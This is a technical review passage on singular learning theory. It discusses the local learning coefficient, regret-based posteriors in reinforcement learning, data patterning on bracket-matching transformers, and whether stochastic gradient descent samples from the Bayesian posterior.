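The predictions were right, but probably not because of a split posterior. A linear network's posterior shifts gradually between ranks, so it doesn't have two separate regions. The sampler couldn't have covered two regions anyway, because it was pulled towards the checkpoint with strength 5,000. That keeps each weight within about 0.014 of its checkpoint value, even where the loss is flat.

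Gradient descent alone can produce a peak in the influence of data. An example is the linear network with two weights from the section on deep linear networks, with a target of 1 and an initial product of 0.001. Raising the target by 1% in the training data makes the network learn slightly sooner. This lowers the loss on the original target by about 0.01 when the product is halfway to its final value, but changes it by less than 0.0002 well before or well after that. Lee and colleagues' formula for the linear network likewise derives the influence from how much of each direction the network has learned. Their experiment supports the claim that the influence of data depends on the stage of training, but it doesn't test whether a Bayesian transition causes the change.

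They also measured influence in language models. For tokens with a structural role, such as delimiters and repeated phrases, influence changed suddenly at points in training that matched stages already known from earlier work.

### A posterior for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network gets rewards for its actions instead of correct answers to imitate. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The regret $G(w)$ of a policy is the highest total reward that any policy can expect, minus what this policy can expect. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, put regret where the loss usually stands, and define the posterior density as proportional to

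$$\varphi(w)\,e^{-nG_n(w)}.$$

An agent produces its own data, so the $n$ episodes used to compute the estimate $G_n$ come from earlier versions of the policy. Elliott and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each episode's regret by the episode's probability under the candidate policy, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The environment's unknown dynamics cancel in this ratio, leaving only the probabilities of the actions.

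They prove that the free energy of a region is again $nG_n+\lambda\log n$, up to smaller terms. Their main condition is that no episode can do better than the optimal expected reward from its starting point. This is true if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. The policies an agent passes through before reaching an optimal one need a further condition on variance, which has to be checked case by case. The theorem also assumes that the policy depends analytically on the weights, but the network in their experiment uses ReLUs, which aren't analytic.

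Unlike a log-likelihood, regret has no natural unit. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which policy is best, but it multiplies regret by ten, so each crossing occurs at roughly a tenth as many episodes. The sample size at a crossing is therefore meaningful only for a given reward scale.

Elliott and colleagues used the formula to predict that training would move between plateaus through sudden drops in regret, and that the LLC would rise at each drop. Others had already observed such plateaus in reinforcement learning, but the prediction about the LLC was more specific.

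### The mouse and the cheese

Their agent is a mouse in an 11-by-11 room that gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for every step after the first. In a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, the cheese can be anywhere in the room, and in the rest it is in the top-left corner. The network sees the whole room, and training makes its actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows.

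With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\gamma=0.98$, most agents learned three policies in turn. Each policy is simple enough that its regret can be calculated from the rules of the game. The regrets in the table are for perfect versions of the policies with no time limit. The LLC estimates are averages over 25 training runs.

| Policy | Regret | LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random | 0.51 | 28.4 | 5.7 |
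| Go to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 0.37 | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Go straight to the cheese | 0 | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The estimate rose rapidly at each transition, as predicted. In every run it fell slowly during the last phase, although the policy and its regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think gradient descent was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy.

They connect the intermediate plateaus to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal other than the one its designer intended. In one of their runs, if training had stopped after 2,000 steps, the agent would have headed for the corner instead of the cheese. On their account, the posterior may favour the simpler policy of heading for the corner, as long as its advantage in complexity exceeds $n/\log n$ times its extra regret, whereas the usual explanation would be that training hadn't finished.

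The numbers in the table don't clearly support this explanation for the middle policy. The posterior would favour that policy at some sample size only if the first transition accounted for a smaller share of the total rise in the LLC than of the total fall in regret. It accounts for 33% of the rise and 27% of the fall. Ignoring constants, the posterior would therefore shift directly from the first policy to the last, at about 5,000 episodes. If the middle policy's LLC were below about 110, which the spread of the estimates doesn't rule out, the posterior would favour it, but only briefly, whereas the agents usually stayed at that policy for a long time.

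The formula better predicts how the pattern varies between settings. As $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ increase, the middle policy accounts for a smaller share of the fall in regret, from about 35% at $\alpha=0.4$ and $\gamma=0.97$ to 24% at $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=0.99$. If the coefficients stay the same, agents should skip this policy more often at high values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, and they did. Elliott and colleagues never saw it at $\gamma=0.99$ with $\alpha$ at 0.6 or 0.7, and only some runs went through it at $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=0.98$.

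The timing is a different matter. Elliott and colleagues found that the number of training steps before the agent reached the middle policy closely followed

$$-180.2+687.9\,\alpha+\frac{15.1}{1-\gamma},$$

with errors of at most 9.1%. They fitted this equation after the runs, and it contains neither the regret nor the LLC. The free energy formula gives different results, again assuming that the coefficients don't depend on the settings:

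| Change in settings | Change in the predicted crossing | Change in the fitted time |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.6, with $\gamma=0.98$ | 19% earlier | 16% later |
| $\gamma$ from 0.97 to 0.99, with $\alpha=0.5$ | 10 to 20% later | 2.5 times as long |

Raising $\alpha$ increases how much regret the agent avoids by leaving the first policy, so the posterior should switch sooner. But training uses only the episodes in which the mouse finds the cheese. A mouse that moves up or left at random always reaches the corner eventually, but seldom finds cheese placed elsewhere. A higher $\alpha$ therefore leaves fewer episodes to learn from, which may be why the agents took longer to switch. Elliott and colleagues call the relation between their posterior and SGD's behaviour an open problem.

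### Has anyone predicted a transition before it happened?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, calls the current evidence for the LLC "largely retrospective". Researchers detect a transition and match it to a known event after training has finished. According to the survey, nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition in advance. Barez and colleagues criticize nearly all proposed early-warning signals for the same reason, since researchers usually identify the finished mechanism first and then look for traces of it in earlier checkpoints.

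The language-model stages fit this description, as does the sign change in the particle simulator. Wang and colleagues formed their expectations about code before taking measurements, but training had already finished. Chen and colleagues calculated which solution would replace which in their small autoencoder, but they confirmed the change in the posterior, and SGD never made it.

Elliott and colleagues come closer. They predicted that the LLC would rise at each drop in regret, and the estimates could have contradicted this. But the prediction was about transitions in general and didn't specify which policy the agent would adopt next or at what step. The pattern of skipped policies would have been a better prediction if anyone had calculated it before the runs.

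The retraining experiments are the best counterexamples to a broad reading of the verdict, that these measurements can only describe the past. Hitchcock and colleagues predicted which data would speed up learning, and Lee and colleagues used their estimates to identify when removing an example would do the most damage. Both predictions were about runs that hadn't yet taken place. But both relied on an earlier run of nearly the same network that had already gone through the same change, so neither could have been used to predict an ability that no previous run had shown. The experiments therefore don't contradict the survey's narrower claim about transitions.

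Other methods have passed stricter tests than the LLC has. Barez and colleagues cite work by Snell and colleagues, who fine-tuned small models on a task and measured how much earlier the ability then appeared. They used this to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. In a comparable test of the LLC, researchers would record a prediction partway through a training run of which ability will appear next and by what step, then continue training.

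## Bracket matching, where the training data were altered to choose the solution

Hitchcock and colleagues altered their training data to change how quickly a network learned. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to change which solution networks learn by choosing data that would raise one solution's LLC relative to another's. They then trained new networks on the altered data and checked which solution those networks learned.

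### Two rules that fit the same strings

The task comes from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* A small transformer reads a string of up to 40 round brackets and labels it true or false. It could use either of two rules:

- The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
- The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

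The string `(())()` satisfies both rules, while `))((` satisfies only the counting rule. Li and colleagues kept strings like `))((` out of the training data. Half of the 200,000 training strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither, so a network can label them all correctly with either rule. To see which rule a network had learned, they tested it on 1,000 of the excluded strings and measured its rejection rate, the share of those strings it rejects. The rate is 0% for a network that counts and 100% for one that checks nesting.

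Architecture made a large difference across the 270 transformers trained. None of the 90 one-layer networks learned the nesting rule, and only 2% of the two-layer networks leaned towards counting. Weight decay favoured counting in networks with one or three layers, but nesting in those with two. Many networks followed neither rule exactly. Of the 90 with three layers, 20 rejected fewer than 10% of the test strings, 13 rejected at least 90%, and 57 fell in between.

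### From a target to a new dataset

When two solutions have equal training loss, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. Altering the data to raise the nesting solution's LLC more than the counting solution's should therefore steer training towards counting.

Wang and Murfet look for such data using susceptibilities, which measure how a sampled quantity responds to a small change in the data. They arrange these in a matrix $\chi$ with one row for each solution and one column for each training string. If $dh$ lists small changes in the weights of the strings, the two solutions' LLCs should change by

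$$d\mu=\chi\,dh,$$

up to a constant factor. Someone who wants a particular change $d\mu$ can solve this backwards:

$$dh=\chi^{\dagger}d\mu.$$

Here $\chi^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\chi$, which gives the smallest change in the data that has the desired effect. If the two rows of $\chi$ are uncorrelated and have equal norm, then to favour nesting, each string's weight should change in proportion to its susceptibility at the counting solution minus its susceptibility at the nesting solution.

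The experiment used this gap as a guide and didn't apply the calculated weights directly:

1. Wang and Murfet took 30 of the original networks, with two or three layers, and measured their susceptibilities to 1,024 training strings.
2. They averaged the results over the three networks with the highest rejection rates (all about 91%) and over the three with the lowest (11%, 0.1% and 0%).
3. They inspected the strings for which the two averages differed most. At one extreme were "almost nested" strings, which are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. At the other were "almost equal" strings, whose counts differ by two and in which closing brackets are ahead for at least as long as opening ones.
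4. They generated about 18,300 new strings of the first kind and 19,000 of the second, and used several copies of each to replace some of the false strings in the training data.
5. They estimated the LLCs of 15 existing three-layer networks on the original data and on both altered datasets.
6. They trained 100 new networks on each of the three datasets.

| Training data | Added strings as a share of all false strings | Estimated LLCs of existing networks | Mean rejection rate of new networks |
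|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | | 31.0% |
| Almost nested | 37% | Rise for nesting, hardly change for counting | 0.4% |
| Almost equal | 70% | Fall for both, most for nesting | 49.7% |

All 100 networks trained on the almost-nested data learned to count. For the other datasets, Wang and Murfet report mean rejection rates instead of the number of networks that learned each rule. The means would equal the share of networks that check nesting if every network followed one rule exactly, but many of the original networks didn't.

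The 100 runs on each dataset combine ten random initialisations with ten orders of the data, so they aren't fully independent. This makes the rise from 31% to 50% less certain, but it hardly affects the almost-nested result, because no network learned nesting there.

### Did the data act through the LLC?

The susceptibilities correctly predicted the direction of both shifts before the retraining, but weren't used to predict their size. Wang and Murfet attribute the weaker effect of the almost-equal data to such strings already being more common. About 3.7% of random strings are almost equal, compared with 0.5% that are almost nested.

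The almost-equal strings were predicted to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but the LLC estimates fell for every network. They fell most for the networks that check nesting, so the difference between the solutions still moved in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a method based on infinitesimal changes.

Even for small changes to the data, the susceptibility and the LLC can move in opposite directions, because the susceptibility tracks the loss on the old data while the new LLC depends on the loss on the new data. Wang and Murfet nevertheless take a positive susceptibility to mean that more weight on a string raises the LLC. In the one-weight example from the previous section, the susceptibility was negative when new data made the loss steeper. Yet with the sampler settings used for the bracket task, changing the loss from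 $5w^2$ to $6w^2$ raises the LLC estimate from 0.33 to 0.35. The LLC estimates on the altered data are therefore better evidence than the susceptibilities.

Those estimates have their own weakness, because the 15 networks were trained on the original data and may not be at a minimum of the loss on the altered data. A gradient of length 0.5 would lower the estimate by 5 at these settings, according to Cai's formula for a plain slope, which might explain some of the unexpected fall.

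Even with exact LLCs, the free energy formula wouldn't predict a shift from 31% to 50%. With 200,000 training strings, each unit of difference in the LLC multiplies the posterior odds by 200,000, constants aside. A Bayesian learner would therefore learn the same rule almost every time, unless the two LLCs were nearly identical. Odds of 69 to 31 correspond to a difference of only 0.07. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that they assume SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours. They count their results as further evidence for this assumption, but the results support it only for the direction of the shift.

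The altered data could also have worked through the loss. Two networks that label every string correctly can still have different losses if one is more confident than the other. Over 200,000 strings, an average difference of 0.0001 in loss per string changes the free energy by 20, as much as an LLC difference of 1.6. If nesting networks are less confident about almost-nested strings, adding many such strings would put them at a disadvantage even if the LLCs stayed the same.

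A simpler explanation is that the added strings change which clues are useful. An almost-nested string breaks the nesting rule only at its last two brackets, so looking for earlier violations doesn't help, but the final count gives the answer. An almost-equal string usually has many violations, but its bracket counts differ by only two, so the violations are easier to detect. One could have predicted both shifts from this without the LLC.

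Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, selected between rules in a similar way but did not measure the LLC. They trained transformers to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a network that has learned English grammar produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while one that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules gave the right answer for every question in training.

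Qin and colleagues also trained the networks to repeat statements, and varied those statements. When the statements had clauses in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", most networks learned the grammatical rule. When clauses came only at the end, or there were no statements to repeat, none of the 50 random seeds produced a network that learned it. Qin and colleagues chose the data because of a claim in linguistics that clauses in the middle of sentences are important for learning syntax.

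### What an intervention adds to observation

When the LLC and a network's behaviour change at the same time, both changes may have a common cause. Wang and Murfet altered the data and trained again, so they could show that the change caused more networks to learn one of the rules, which studies that only followed the LLC through training could not show.

Li and colleagues show that observation can mislead on this task, because an attention head can be a reliable sign that a network follows the nesting rule and still interfere with following it. In some networks, a head tracks the places where a string breaks the rule. Of the two- and three-layer networks that had such a head on the training data, 96% rejected more than half of the test strings. But when Li and colleagues replaced the attention patterns with uniform attention, networks with the most common type of tracking head on the test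 strings became better at following the rule.

The LLC could likewise indicate which rule a network will learn without being the reason the network learns it. Changing the data changed the LLCs, losses and gradients together, and the results were compared only with those from the original data. A more informative test would be to retrain with strings for which the estimated LLCs point to one rule and the obvious clues point to the other.

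The method also needs examples of both solutions. Wang and Murfet say they steered training using only strings that both rules classify identically. This is true of the strings they added, but they used the excluded test strings to decide which rule each network had learned. Without these strings, or without trained networks of both kinds, they would have had no susceptibilities to compare. The method can therefore influence which known solution a network learns, but it can't reveal an unknown one.

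### Speeding up and suppressing a copying circuit

The other main experiment concerns the induction circuit, which copies earlier text, in the 3-million-parameter language model from the previous section. Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of all 16 attention heads to each token in part of the training data. The second principal component of these measurements separates tokens that continue a repeated phrase from other tokens. Wang and Murfet then weighted each token in the loss according to its position along this component.

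Wang and Murfet trained four networks for each of four settings, in which tokens strongly associated with copying had a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens less strongly associated with copying had weights between that value and 1, and the rest kept a weight of 1. Measuring susceptibilities for the whole training set would have taken too much computation, so they used enough text for about 4,000 steps and repeated it up to about 20,000 steps. The networks trained with every weight at 1 served as controls, because they saw the same repeated text.

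With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier than in the controls and attended more strongly to the text to be copied. The controls usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while networks with a weight of 4 often had three. These effects were in the direction Wang and Murfet predicted, but they didn't predict the step at which the circuit would form.

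As a side effect, removing the copying tokens changed how the heads responded to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words. The controls had the lowest loss on ordinary text, so strengthening the circuit didn't make the model better overall.

This experiment is weaker evidence about singular learning theory than the bracket experiment. Giving repeated phrases no weight in training should make a network less likely to learn to copy them, and giving them extra weight should make it more likely. One could test whether susceptibilities add anything by reweighting repeated word pairs found by a simple text search and comparing the results. Such a search would also take far less computation, since measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much as training the model. The target was also a pattern of responses across heads, so the experiment doesn't test whether training favors a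 solution with a lower LLC.

In an appendix, Wang and Murfet predict a structure that earlier runs hadn't shown. In the map of the model's susceptibilities, spacing tokens form a fin, arranged by how many spaces come before each one. Wang and Murfet guessed by analogy that long sequences of closing curly brackets would produce a similar fin, added such sequences to the training data, and found one in the retrained model. The prediction concerned a feature of the map rather than an ability of the model.

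### Larger models and other architectures

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Reward models score language models' answers and often favour long or heavily formatted ones. The researchers reweighted 74,508 pairs of answers to reduce this bias. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when the better answer had the plainer style. When the better answer had the more elaborate style, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, as intended.

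They also tried weights based only on length, a type of control that the bracket experiment lacked. These weights overcorrected the bias and reduced performance on a separate benchmark much more than the susceptibility-based weights did, so the susceptibilities contained useful information beyond length.

Without new measurements, the same data weights raised accuracy in the plainer-style cases by 16.0 percentage points in a smaller model from the same family and by 13.6 in a larger one. In Llama 3.1 8B, from a different family, accuracy rose by only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. All of these models are transformers. The study targeted losses on a benchmark instead of LLCs, and the researchers chose the target and its strength by trying several. The results therefore support using susceptibilities to choose data, but not the claim that the LLC determines which solution a network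 learns.

An obvious next architecture to test on the bracket task is the LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. Every LSTM that Li and colleagues trained rejected more than 60% of the test strings, so none had learned to count. Wang and Murfet's procedure couldn't start from these LSTMs, because it needs examples of networks that learned each rule. But one could train LSTMs on the almost-nested strings found with transformers and see whether they learn to count too.

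## Direct comparisons of stochastic gradient descent with the Bayesian posterior

Wang and Murfet chose their training data on the assumption that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours, and most of the explanations in earlier sections depend on the same assumption. Levine writes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning, but that whether gradient descent selects the same solutions is a central open question. A few researchers have compared SGD with the posterior directly.

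The strong version of the assumption is that SGD samples from the posterior, so if someone trains many networks, their final parameters are distributed like draws from it. The weak version is only that SGD more often finds the solutions to which the posterior gives more probability. Suppose the posterior gives one solution 99% of its probability and another 1%, while SGD reaches them in 70% and 30% of runs. SGD is then a poor sampler, but the posterior can still be used to predict which solution is more common.

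### Why SGD is unlikely to be an exact sampler

A sampler has to move between regions often enough that the share of time it spends in each matches that region's probability. A training run follows one path from one starting point and may never reach the region with the most posterior mass. In the small autoencoder, SGD never moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. Training many networks from random starting points produces a distribution, but unlike the posterior, it depends on how the starting points were chosen and when training stopped.

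SGD's noise also differs from SGLD's. SGLD adds random noise of the same size to every weight, whereas SGD's only noise comes from the choice of examples in each batch, so its size and direction depend on the current weights. If a network fits every training example perfectly under a squared-error loss, every example's gradient is zero and SGD stops changing the weights, even though the posterior still has some width around that solution.

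Weight decay causes a further mismatch. Minimising $L(w)+\gamma\|w\|^2$ corresponds to a prior proportional to $e^{-n\gamma\|w\|^2}$, which becomes stronger as $n$ grows, while Watanabe's theorem assumes a fixed prior. Counting the penalty as part of the loss keeps the prior fixed, but it can change the learning coefficient. In the two-layer linear network with one unit per layer and a target of 1, every setting with $w_1w_2=1$ fits, and $\lambda=1/2$. A small penalty leaves only two best settings, one with both weights positive and one with both negative, and $\lambda$ rises to 1.

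### Sampling around a single minimum

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) states conditions under which SGD's noise would make it sample from the posterior. The covariance of the gradients would have to be the same everywhere and equally large in all directions. SGD would then follow the Langevin equation, which describes a particle that moves downhill while receiving random kicks. The strength of the kicks acts as a temperature. At a temperature of 1, the particle samples from the posterior, and its chance of being near a given minimum is proportional to that minimum's evidence. The evidence is the posterior mass $Z_n$ from which the free energy is calculated, so under these conditions the free energy would predict how often SGD ends up in each region.

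*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) considers a single minimum. With a constant learning rate, the weights first approach the minimum and then bounce around it, eventually settling into a stationary distribution, which further steps leave unchanged. With well-chosen settings, this distribution approximates the posterior. An earlier version, *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016), makes this claim specifically for the limit of large data.

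A calculation for one weight shows how the match works. Let the loss near the minimum be $\tfrac12hw^2$, and let $c$ be the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. With learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$, SGD gives the weight a variance of about $\eta c/(2Bh)$, while the posterior gives it $1/(nh)$. The two agree if

$$\eta=\frac{2B}{nc}.$$

With 50,000 examples, batches of 500 and $c=1$, the learning rate would have to be 0.02, which is an ordinary value.

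This works for all the weights at once only if $c$ is the same in every direction. When a model can reproduce the true distribution, $c$ instead equals the curvature $h$. SGD then gives every direction the same variance, $\eta/(2B)$, while the posterior spreads out more in flatter directions. The table compares two minima with the same loss, using the settings above.

| | Minimum A | Minimum B |
|---|---|---|
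| Directions in which the loss rises | 10 | 5 |
| Curvature $h$ in each of them | 1 | 10 |
| $\lambda$ | 5 | 2.5 |
| Average rise in loss under the posterior | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Average rise in loss under SGD | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

The rise in loss under the posterior depends on the number of constrained directions, while the rise under SGD depends on the sum of their curvatures. The free energy formula favours B by about 27, ignoring constant terms. SGD's noise raises the loss five times as much at B as at A, so SGD may favour A if it tends to leave minima where its noise raises the loss more. The posterior and SGD can therefore rank minima differently even when the minima are ordinary and bowl-shaped.

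Degenerate minima are another problem for the analysis by Mandt and colleagues. As Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) point out in *Almost Bayesian*, the analysis requires the loss to be quadratic around the minimum, which isn't true of neural networks in general. It is therefore most reliable for regular models, where singular learning theory has little to add.

### Counting how often SGD finds each function

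The best evidence that SGD resembles a Bayesian learner comes from comparing functions instead of parameters. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) estimated the probability that a network trained by SGD, or a variant of it, learns a particular function that fits the training set. They compared this with the probability that a network with random parameters computes the same function, given that the network fits the training set, and did so for a range of architectures and datasets. The paper tests a claim by Joar Skalse, a co-author who proposed the polynomial learner discussed earlier, that gradient descent behaves much like sampling from the parameter settings that fit the data.

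They estimated the SGD probability by repeatedly training networks to zero error. They estimated the Bayesian probability with Gaussian processes, which describe the functions that very wide networks with random parameters compute. This avoids sampling from the posterior of a large network.

Mingard and colleagues found that a tiny fraction of the possible functions had most of the Bayesian posterior probability, and that SGD mostly found functions from this same small group. Within the group, a function's posterior probability was closely correlated with the probability that SGD found it. They conclude that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser" when the posterior strongly prefers some functions to others, and that SGD isn't the main source of a network's inductive bias. They also report smaller differences between SGD and the posterior that depend on training settings.

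This supports the weak version of the assumption, at least for functions whose probabilities differ greatly. It's less informative about functions with similar probabilities, because an error of a factor of ten is enough to reverse their order. Probabilities that range over many orders of magnitude can be highly correlated on a logarithmic scale even if individual values are off by that much.

The result also doesn't show that the learning coefficient predicts what SGD learns. The Bayesian probability of a function here comes from how much of the prior's volume contains parameters that compute it. In the polynomial learner, this volume gave one function a 17 to 1 advantage, although every function that fit the data had the same $\lambda$. A Gaussian process calculation also doesn't estimate $\lambda$, so SGD could follow the Bayesian probabilities closely even where the $\lambda\log n$ term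 describes them badly.

The comparison also depends on when training stops. Mingard and colleagues compared networks that had reached zero training error. A network that groks can reach this point long before it generalises, so it computes one function when it first fits the data and another later. A fixed posterior can't give most of its probability to both functions.

### A stationary distribution with zero volume

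*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2025) gives the strongest mathematical result against the claim that stochastic gradient descent samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior. Its simplest example is a network that computes $uwx$ from an input $x$, with squared-error loss. Doubling $u$ and halving $w$ doesn't change the network's output, so the solutions form a valley of equal loss.

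Let $g$ be the derivative of the loss on one batch with respect to the product $uw$. An SGD step changes $u$ by $-\eta gw$ and $w$ by $-\eta gu$. Squaring the new weights and subtracting gives

$$(u^2-w^2)_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta^2g^2)\,(u^2-w^2)_{\text{old}}.$$

As long as $\eta g$ is small, the difference between the squared weights shrinks at every step, whether $g$ is positive or negative. Gradient descent on the full dataset loses this effect as it converges, because $g$ goes to zero. With SGD on noisy data, $g$ keeps fluctuating from batch to batch, and the difference eventually disappears.

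Ziyin and colleagues call this the law of balance and prove a general version for any loss that has this rescaling symmetry. The symmetry exists between adjacent layers of ReLU networks, and often between the key and query weights in a transformer. In the general version, the gradient noise in the two sets of weights becomes equal, but the weights themselves may still differ in size. Ziyin and colleagues observed this in a ReLU network with 200 hidden units.

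In the example with two weights, SGD ends up on the lines $u=w$ and $u=-w$, which have no area. The posterior has a positive density everywhere and gives those lines zero probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, is therefore infinite in both directions between SGD's distribution and the posterior.

In the accompanying experiment, plain gradient descent kept $u^2-w^2$ at its starting value. Gradient descent with added Gaussian noise, the kind SGLD uses, drifted along the valley and was still spreading after 500 steps. SGD had settled on the balanced solutions by then, and its remaining fluctuations were mostly across the valley.

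This rules out exact sampling in the model, but an infinite divergence is less significant than it sounds. Any algorithm that always stops at one point also has an infinite divergence from the posterior, even if that point has the highest posterior density. The two lines also contain a setting for every value of $uw$, so the network can still represent the same functions.

Balancing can also be slow. Suppose the true output is $x$ plus noise, and both $x$ and the noise have variance 1. Near the solution, $g$ has a variance of 4 for a single example. With a learning rate of 0.01, the difference falls to about a third of its initial value after 2,500 steps. With batches of 100, the variance of $g$ is a hundred times lower, and the same decrease takes 250,000 steps. If the network fits every example exactly, $g$ is zero and balancing stops.

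### Does balancing change the ranking?

Moving along a rescaling symmetry changes neither the loss nor the LLC. To test the estimator, Lau and colleagues rescaled two adjacent layers of a small ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed the same, although they had to adapt the sampler's steps to each scale by hand. When such a symmetry relates all the points in a valley, the ranking doesn't depend on which point SGD reaches.

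The choice does matter when some points in the valley are more degenerate than others. Suppose the outputs in the two-weight example are noise unrelated to $x$. The best solutions then lie along the two axes, which are the crossed valleys of earlier sections. SGD makes $u^2$ and $w^2$ equal while keeping $uw$ near zero, so it moves to the crossing. The posterior also moves there, but only gradually as data accumulate. Here SGD favors the more degenerate point, as singular learning theory predicts, and does so more strongly than the posterior. Without noise in the outputs, though, SGD would stay wherever it first reached one of the axes.

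In another case, SGD prefers a solution that the posterior rejects. Near the origin, with $u=w$, a step on one example multiplies both weights by about $1+2\eta xy$, where $y$ is the correct output. Random multiplication can shrink a number even if the average factor is above 1. For example, raising a number by half and then halving the result leaves 75% of the original. Ziyin and colleagues calculate that the weights collapse to zero when

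$$\frac{\eta}{B}>\frac{\mathrm{E}[xy]}{\mathrm{Var}[xy]}.$$

If $y=0.01x$ plus noise of variance 1, the right-hand side is about 0.01. A learning rate of 0.02 with one example per step therefore prevents the network from learning the relation, even with unlimited data, whereas a Bayesian learner with enough data would always learn it. The outcome here depends on the learning rate and batch size, which do not appear in the free energy formula.

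With more typical settings, the effect is small. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128, SGD would miss only relations with a slope below about 0.0008. A Bayesian learner would need more than a million examples to detect a relation that weak. The calculation may not apply to larger networks because, as Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge, they solved only a minimal linear model.

Unlike the posterior, the outcome of SGD in Ziyin and colleagues' model also depends on the initial weights. If all the weights start at zero, they stay there. In wider versions of the network, the number of units that remain active depends on the starting point. They conclude that SGD is a good Bayesian sampler only at small learning rates, and that using it to approximate a posterior may be fundamentally inappropriate when the model has symmetries.

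### A proposed test in deep linear networks

Levine suggests looking for an exact connection in deep linear networks, where researchers can calculate both the training path and the learning coefficients. The open problem is to prove or refute that some measure of complexity rises every time the loss drops to a new plateau.

The LLC can't be this measure, because it is defined at minima and each plateau before the last is at a saddle. As a possible replacement, Levine suggests measuring the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the saddle's, above or below, and finding the exponent with which that volume shrinks as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

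This candidate can't produce a rising staircase. Near a saddle of a linear network, the loss is higher than the saddle's in some places and lower in others. It equals the saddle's on the boundary between these places, which is a surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space. The volume close to such a surface shrinks no faster than $\varepsilon$, so the exponent is at most 1 at every saddle. At the final minimum it can be much larger, such as 12.5 in the network with five inputs and five outputs that Furman and Lau studied. The candidate would therefore stay low until the end of training and then jump.

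### SGD as diffusion through a porous material

Hennick and De Baerdemacker accept that SGD doesn't sample from the posterior, and try to calculate how the two distributions differ. They describe late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which dead ends and narrow passages slow a particle down. In ordinary diffusion, the distance from the starting point grows like the square root of time. Their formula for the distance SGD travels is

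$$R(t)\propto t^{\,1/d_{\text{walk}}},\qquad d_{\text{walk}}=\frac{2\lambda}{d_s}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the LLC, and $d_s$, the spectral dimension, measures how quickly SGD's set of reachable parameter settings grows. If $d_s$ is fixed, SGD moves more slowly when the LLC is higher. But $d_s$ can vary with the LLC, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker also argue that degenerate regions trap SGD because they contain so many good settings. The formula alone therefore doesn't determine whether degeneracy speeds SGD up or slows it down.

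They then derive SGD's long-run distribution within a region where the LLC is roughly constant. It is proportional to $e^{-\gamma L/D}$, where $\gamma$ is a constant and the diffusion coefficient is

$$D=\xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d_s}.$$

The length $\xi$ is the scale at which one averages over the details of the loss. Apart from the prior, SGD's distribution differs from the posterior only in the multiplier in front of the loss, so SGD samples from a tempered posterior, meaning one at a different temperature. Hennick and De Baerdemacker say this explains what Mingard and colleagues observed, and that SGD gives extra weight to the solutions it can easily reach.

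The formula for the long-run distribution holds only inside one region, where all the settings have about the same LLC. Predicting which solution a network learns requires comparing regions, and the derivation doesn't give their relative probabilities.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the formula for distance by measuring how far the weights of several networks moved in late training. The last column of the table is calculated from their exponents.

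| Network | Estimated LLC | $d_s$ | Exponent $1/d_{\text{walk}}$ | Increase in distance after 100 times as many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M (language model) | 32 | 21.4 | 0.33 | 4.7 times |
| TinyStories-33M (language model) | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.49 | 9.6 times |
| ResNet18 (image classifier) | 72.1 | 0.57 | 0.004 | 1.02 times |

Ordinary diffusion would give a tenfold increase. The power law fits the measured distances very well, so these networks move more slowly than ordinary diffusion predicts.

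But the table doesn't test the LLC's role. Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculate $d_s$ by multiplying the measured exponent by twice the LLC, then check their prediction that $d_s$ is never larger than the LLC. This is true whenever the exponent is at most 1/2, so the networks would pass the check with any LLC estimate. A more relevant result comes from networks trained to classify handwritten digits, where the average LLC estimate was strongly correlated with the distance travelled when batches were large and learning rates low.

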